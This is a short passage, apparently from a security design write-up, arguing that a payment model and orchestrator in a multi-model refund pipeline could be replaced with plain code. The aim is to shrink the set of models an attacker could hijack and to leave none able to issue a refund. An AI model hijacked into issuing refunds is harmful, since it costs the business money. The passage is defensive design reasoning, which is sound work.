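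The payment model now has very little to do, because its inputs are typed, the amount and card come from the payment record, and software has already checked the approval. The carrier could replace it with a few lines of ordinary code, and do the same with the orchestrator if the steps always run in the same order. Replacing both would leave an attacker two models to hijack instead of four, and neither could issue a refund.
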